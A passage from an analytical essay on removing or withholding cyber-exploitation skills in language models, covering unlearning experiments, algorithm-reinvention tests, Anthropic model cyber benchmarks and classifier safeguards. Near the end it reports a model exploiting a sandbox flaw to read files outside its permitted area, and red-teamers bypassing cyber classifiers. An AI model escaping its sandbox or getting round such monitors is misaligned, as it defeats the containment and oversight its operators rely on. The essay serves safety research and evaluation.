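| Method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2MU, in the GUARD study | 0.96 | 0.93 | Naturalness 0.02 out of 1 |
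| GUARD | 0.84 | 0.62 | Naturalness 0.85 out of 1 |
| R2MU, in the REDaCT study | 1.00 | 0.999 | Collapse in every case |
| REDaCT | 1.00 | 0.977 | No collapse |

GUARD kept the model's general reasoning almost intact. The average score on three tests was 0.47, compared with 0.48 before removal and 0.39 with R2MU. But much of the removed information remained in the reasoning traces, and rephrased or persistent questions lowered GUARD's answer score from 0.84 to between 0.78 and 0.80. REDaCT kept forgotten facts out of the answers even when a question drew on several of them at once, though with the smallest forget set, 7% of these indirect questions led to collapse.

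Both methods make the model decline gracefully, which is useful when someone has asked a company to stop repeating their data. Neither shows that the model has lost an ability. Like Key Space Detection, REDaCT is a removable filter and would probably have the same trouble distinguishing exploit development from debugging.

### From family trees to programming

None of these studies removed a skill, so what they imply about skills is an inference from facts.

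In the family experiment, the developer deletes facts and leaves the 48 rules alone. In exploit development, the equivalent of those rules is general reasoning and programming, which let the model derive one piece of knowledge from another. The starting facts include how programs use memory and what a processor does with an instruction. If a technique follows from these facts, every way of deriving it uses component abilities, so blocking them all means removing those abilities.

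DUMIC's approach would still help where every route to the skill requires a piece of knowledge that little else needs. Knowledge of an undocumented file format might qualify, but a technique that a good programmer could deduce from how memory works would not.

Tools make the comparison worse for the developer. If the facts about Wyatt's family are gone, no amount of thought will bring them back. A model that can run code, however, can make observations that nobody put in its training data. With $E$ for what it learns by running programs, the relevant condition becomes

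$$k \notin \Omega\big((K \setminus U) \cup E,\; R\big),$$

and a developer who edits the model controls only $U$.

However, deductive closure doesn't account for how hard something is to derive. Every algorithm follows in principle from arithmetic and the rules of a programming language, so by that standard no developer could remove an algorithm while sparing programming. But some algorithms took brilliant people years to find. For procedures, it therefore makes more sense to measure how often a model finds the missing one within a given number of attempts.

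### Reinventing an algorithm

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, then gave them programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. Their paper, *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, appears to report the only experiment that removes a procedure and lets the model try to rebuild it by reasoning and testing code.

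To remove the algorithm, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions about it, rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They kept the later programming problems out of this training so that the model wouldn't simply learn to fail them. In the second phase, the model could run Python and submit solutions. A solution counted only if it passed every test within a time limit set to match the target algorithm's efficiency. After a failed submission, a copy of the same unlearned model commented on what had gone wrong.

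Each model attempted each algorithm 128 times without help, 128 times with a general hint and 128 times with a step-by-step description in words. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rates on a few of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Builds compact codes | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Finds shortest routes | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
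| Moore vote | Finds a majority item with one counter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| KMP | Searches text for a word | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Strassen | Speeds up matrix multiplication | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Average of all 20 | | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |

Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms at least once. Gemma-4-12B recovered 11, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not write long traces, recovered 6. All three failed on the same nine. The unrecovered algorithms were mostly ones that a programming site rates as harder, but they also included Moore vote, which is only a few lines long. Moore vote depends on one unobvious idea, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded every time when the description included that idea.

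Feedback on failed solutions helped the models persist. Without it, their traces grew shorter each round, and some gave up or blamed the testing system. In one run with feedback, a model tried and discarded slower methods before reaching something like Dijkstra's algorithm in the eleventh round. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, feedback from its own copy raised the average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and feedback from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%, but the number of algorithms it recovered was 10 in all three cases. Feedback, like repeated attempts in general, helped only where the model sometimes had the right idea.

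Some of these successes were probably memory rather than reinvention. When questioned after unlearning, the models still revealed something about the target in 4% to 10% of answers on average, and in 18% to 28% for Dijkstra's algorithm. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on what the models can reinvent. The difference between memory and reinvention matters less to a developer worried about misuse, since the model ends up with a working procedure either way.

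The failures are harder to interpret. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues prevented four models from writing the algorithm's name, without changing any weights, and the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points. So a model can have all the knowledge it needs for a task and still fail because it has lost a cue that would help it retrieve that knowledge. Some of the nine missing algorithms may therefore still have been in the weights. A comparison with a retrained reference model would help settle this, but Zhao and colleagues judged it too expensive.

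General damage could also explain part of the loss. On average, removing a single algorithm lowered Gemma-4-12B's score from 71.8% to 65.8% on a programming benchmark and from 82.2% to 68.0% on competition mathematics. Removing one routine used in file compression lowered its mathematics score to 45.6%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by contrast, lost no programming ability on average. Still, Gemma's losses are large for the removal of one procedure, and exploit development involves many.

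Zero successes in 128 attempts also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, so someone who could automate thousands of attempts might succeed. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and larger ones would probably recover more.

The experiment somewhat supports removing skill-specific knowledge, at least where a technique depends on an idea that is hard to find. Each programming problem came with a complete set of tests, which made rebuilding the technique easier than it would usually be, but the time limit usually ruled out solutions that were merely good enough. An attacker rarely needs one particular technique, so a slower or clumsier method may still work if the model can't rediscover the elegant one. A developer would have to make all of these methods equally hard to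 find.

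## What happened when frontier models were not trained on cyber tasks?

Most of the experiments so far used small models, with facts, puzzles or harmless skills in place of a dangerous one. Anthropic's recent models provide a rougher test at full scale. In 2026, the company tried to hold back the cyber skills of one Claude model. It then released others without deliberately training them on cybersecurity tasks, while still improving their programming. Anthropic published their scores on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, which show how much of the skill they learned anyway.

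### An attempt to hold the skill back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and planned to try new cyber safeguards on less capable models before widely releasing a model like it. The first of these less capable models, Claude Opus 4.7, came out about a week later. While training it, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities. The company has not publicly said what those efforts were.

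The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in open-source projects. In CyberGym, the model gets a general description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. In Firefox 147, the model starts from known crashes in the browser and must write an exploit. The Firefox figure is the share of trials with at least partial success.

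| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 15.2% | 35.2% |

Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming but no better at CyberGym. It solved about 10 fewer of the 1,507 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. If Anthropic's efforts affected the score, they probably cancelled an improvement that better programming would have brought.

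On the Firefox test, the rate of partial success more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *Firefox 147*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, and the Opus 4.7 figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's results for the same model vary a little between runs, but not enough to explain a 20-point difference. Complete exploits remained rare, at 1.2% of trials.

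Opus 4.7 did badly on ExploitBench, which splits exploit development into 16 abilities. When prompted to keep going, it demonstrated an average of 3.66 abilities, barely more than the 3.17 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model. The low score could mean that the efforts worked, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how Opus 4.7 would have scored without them.

### Four tests of finding and exploiting flaws

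A simpler approach is to avoid deliberately training a model on cyber tasks. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvements. It gives a similar account of Claude Sonnet 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8, released in May, although the cyber chapter of that model's system card doesn't mention it.

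The Opus 5 card compares the model with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which was then Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than their refusals.

OSS-Fuzz gives the model the least guidance. It is named after a Google project that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to find crashes. Anthropic gives the model one of about 830 entry points into 228 of these programs, with no hint of where a flaw might be. The model has to find a flaw in an up-to-date version of the program and exploit it as fully as it can. A crash earns 0.2, and control over what the program does next earns 1.0, with three grades in between.

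In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 found in that browser version. Each trial names one as a starting point, but the model can survey them all and choose the most promising. The model earns full marks for a working exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere, and half marks for controlling a register, a small storage slot in the processor. The target is only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that would normally help contain an attack.

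ExploitBench gives the model a flawed version of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that repairs it. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each of the 41 flaws. In half of the runs, if the model stopped early, it received an automatic prompt to keep trying.

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. The model has to choose between branches, recover from errors and cope with monitoring systems that respond to it. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so models can't have seen the answers in training. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

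| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, average abilities shown, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
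| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

### A steep rise without targeted training

Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8. It produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2, and its rate of full exploits on Firefox was six times as high. If Anthropic's account is right, general progress alone produced most of a skill that the company had chosen not to teach. Opus 5 also showed slightly more abilities on ExploitBench (10.14) than Mythos Preview (9.90), which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

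A model could improve this steeply without learning anything specific to exploits. Suppose an exploit takes 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. Opus 4.8's rate of 2 in 410 then corresponds to a success rate of 77% per step, since $0.77^{20} \approx 0.005$. Opus 5's 99 in 410 corresponds to 93% per step, and Mythos 5's 132 to a little over 94%. In this example, a model that makes about a third as many mistakes per step completes about fifty times as many exploits. Developers aim for this kind of improvement when they train a model to finish long programming tasks.

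The CyScenarioBench score rose much less, from 24.4% to 33.7%. Of the tests, this one depends most on combining stages over a long operation, so general progress did not improve every part of the skill equally. But it has only nine challenges, so one or two unusual ones could greatly affect the average.

### Where Opus 5 lagged

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not as good at exploiting them. A developer who withholds cyber training would hope for this pattern. Finding flaws relies heavily on the ability to read code, which the model has to keep, while exploiting them draws more on specialized knowledge and practice.

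The evidence that the two models are equally good at finding flaws is weaker than it looks, because the OSS-Fuzz test may no longer distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview had some success on 76.7% of targets, and Mythos 5.1, a later model, on 78.7%. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on this measure despite being better at developing exploits, so the test may have a practical ceiling at around 80%.

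Anthropic also treats partial success on Firefox as a measure of finding flaws. But that test gives the model the crashes, and controlling a register is already a step towards an exploit. The score therefore measures how well a model begins an exploit more than how well it searches for flaws.

For exploitation, the lag varies widely. Opus 5 produced 75% as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 59% as many on Firefox, and 31% as many top scores on OSS-Fuzz. The two models had only 17 successes combined on OSS-Fuzz, so chance could account for a good part of that gap. The Firefox gap, 131 versus 221 successes in 250 trials each, is much too large to be due to chance.

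The Firefox figures have another weakness, because a model can use the same easy flaw in trial after trial. Mythos Preview completed an exploit in about 71% of trials when all the flaws were available. With the two easiest flaws removed, it completed one in only 4.4% of trials, though it still had at least partial success in 85.2%, according to *Firefox 147*. A high score can therefore come from reliably exploiting one or two flaws rather than many different ones. Opus 5's rise to 52.4% may partly be a gain in this kind of reliability.

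Repeated attempts would also narrow the gap, since an attacker usually needs only one working exploit. If attempts were independent, five attempts on the Firefox test would give Opus 5 a 98% chance of at least one full exploit, compared with 37% for Opus 4.8 and nearly 100% for Mythos 5. Real attempts are not fully independent, but a lag of this size would probably delay an attacker more than stop them.

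Anthropic also reports results on ExploitGym, a test with 869 real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5 when each attempt had two hours. The model being tested judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so small differences between models are less reliable.

### The same model on simulated networks

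The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no such lag when it tried an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. AISI describes these as simulated networks, built by experts, in which an attacker already inside must work through a chain of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reproduces AISI's finding that the model "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview".

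- "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network. Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the two Mythos models.
- "Doing Life" is similar but adds basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any model before it, though on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models.
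- "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not, but on average it got further than Mythos 5.

AISI judges that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. The test ranges have no human defenders, and they record suspicious activity but don't respond to it.

This result may differ from the exploit tests because of the weaknesses in the ranges, which include outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker on such a network can often use existing methods, so the hard part is keeping track of a long operation and recovering when something fails. Opus 5 had plenty of training in both from ordinary tasks, so withholding practice at writing new exploits would make little difference to this sort of attack.

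However, CyScenarioBench also tests long operations, and Opus 5 scored well below Mythos 5 on it. Its scenarios include monitoring that responds to the attacker, which may explain the different result, but the tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

The ranges may also be too coarse to show a gap. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. The other two ranges were too hard for either Opus 5 or Mythos 5 to complete, so only their partial progress can be compared.

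Similarly, AISI had already found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, and the difference became clear only on harder tests such as ExploitBench. Two models can therefore perform equally well on AISI's ranges and still differ in their ability to develop exploits.

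### Is the skill a by-product?

According to The Decoder, AISI sees GPT-5.5's results as part of a broader trend of cyberattack skills emerging as a by-product of better autonomy and programming. The speed of progress fits this view. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. But test results alone can't show which training produced a skill, since a developer that had quietly added cyber exercises could get the same results.

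Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 is more useful because the company knows what it trained the model on. That statement and the steep rise from Opus 4.8 are together the best evidence so far that a frontier model can acquire much of a dangerous composite skill without being deliberately taught it. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of transfer on a very small scale, when practice at combining string functions helped a model with number puzzles.

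The statement's value as evidence depends on what counts as a cybersecurity task. Anthropic says that it did not "deliberately" train the model on such tasks, but its ordinary programming exercises could still have included related material. Finding and repairing the cause of a memory error, for example, would count as programming, although it would give the model practice in much of what an attacker does.

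Opus 5's cyber skills may also have come from its training data, which included public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. Anthropic says that it cleaned and filtered this data, but doesn't say that it removed security material. Unless it did, the data contained a great deal about exploits. Some of the generated text could also have come from models with strong cyber skills and passed on some of those skills. Anthropic's account doesn't show that this happened, but doesn't rule it out.

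These models show only what happens when developers leave out practice on cyber tasks, which is a much weaker measure than removing a skill. No one deleted anything from Opus 5, and no one is known to have filtered exploits out of its pretraining data. Its high scores show that developers can't rely on a skill being absent just because they never set out to teach it, but they don't show that a thorough removal would fail.

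### Did leaving out the training help at all?

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploitation as deliberate. The strongest support for this is that Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 or Fable 5 on many tests outside security. Anthropic says Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Opus 5 were simply a weaker model, it should have lagged in programming too.

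But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than cyber training. SecurityWeek describes Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, and Anthropic still called Fable 5 its most capable generally available model. A larger or more expensive model might do better on the hardest tasks even if the two models do equally well on most others. Exploit development is one of the hardest tasks tested, so a small difference in general ability could show up there first.

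The cyber chapter of the Opus 5 card compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 but doesn't state whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, reportedly gained its security skills from general training. If the same is true of Mythos 5, then neither it nor Opus 5 had targeted cyber training, and the gap between them must have some other cause.

Sonnet 5 shows how much general ability matters. Anthropic didn't optimise it for cyber tasks either, but it solved only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges and never completed an exploit on ExploitBench. Opus 5 solved ten times as many challenges and completed 99 exploits. Without cyber training, results thus ranged from almost nothing to nearly the level of Anthropic's best model.

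### The autumn models

Later releases closed the gap between the Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports 222 complete exploits in 410 runs of ExploitBench, full exploits in 98% of Firefox trials, and 17 top scores on OSS-Fuzz, all large gains over Opus 5. Anthropic still places the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk because it has not seen the model develop new kinds of attack, but says the model is getting closer to the higher tier.

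Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, 60 days after Opus 5. It is in the same class as Opus 5 but no longer lagged at exploitation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported there.

The summary of the Opus 5 card says that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks. The corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 does not say this. If Anthropic again left out cyber-specific training, general progress made up for the omission within two months. If Anthropic added it, the result doesn't show how long the effect of leaving it out would have lasted. Either way, Opus 5 is a poor basis for predicting that models in its class will stay weak at exploitation.

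### Guarding a skill that remains

Because the models still have the skill, Anthropic restricts who can use it, mainly with a pair of classifiers. For Opus 5, a probe monitors the model's activations on all traffic and flags apparent harmful cyber use. A separate language model then checks the flagged exchanges, and the two results together determine whether they are blocked. The probe is similar in principle to Key Space Detection, but Anthropic presents it as a safeguard, not as a way to remove the skill.

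Safeguards of this kind have a far larger effect on scores than anything Anthropic is known to have done in training. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in CyberGym without the safeguards and 1.0% with them. On Firefox, the safeguards reduced its rate of at least partial success from 68.8% to zero. On OSS-Fuzz, the share of targets on which it got beyond a simple crash and gained some ability to corrupt memory fell from about 18% to 5%.

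These results don't show what the model could do if someone bypassed the classifiers, so their value depends on how hard the classifiers are to bypass. External testers tried to get Opus 5 to complete a set of harmful tasks. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and got it to complete one, with prompting that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. Two other firms, which spent less time or relied on automated attacks, didn't get it to complete any. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says that bypassing its safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

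A stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 wider safety margins because of their greater cyber skills, and expects these margins to block some harmless requests. Security professionals can apply for exemptions through its Cyber Verification Program.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 take this furthest, because they have identical weights. The public gets Fable 5.1, while vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, most versions of the service pass it to Opus 4.8, an older model that never had much cyber skill. Opus 4.8 therefore takes the place of a model edited to remove the skill. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently in its cyber tests, and concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

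As cheaper models improve, they need the same protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model has the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5, released in late September, was the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards.

Access controls do less to stop a model from using the skill on its own initiative. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the area where it was supposed to work. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A model without the skill could not have done this, which is one reason to keep looking for ways to remove a skill even where access controls work well.

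Anthropic also had to decide how much searching for vulnerabilities to allow with Opus 5. Anyone can ask the model to look for them in source code, the readable text that programmers write, a request that Fable 5 blocked. The classifiers still block the same request for compiled binaries, the versions that computers run. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

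The rule is easy to apply, but it separates defenders from attackers imperfectly. A company may want to check a program it bought without the source code, and Anthropic accepts that some searches in binaries are innocent. The source code of Firefox and V8 is public, so an attacker can ask for flaws in it as easily as a defender can. The classifiers should then block the next step, writing the exploit, but the attacker could get help with that from an open-weight model, which anyone can run without a company's classifiers. AISI found that one such model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was comparable on cyber tasks to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.
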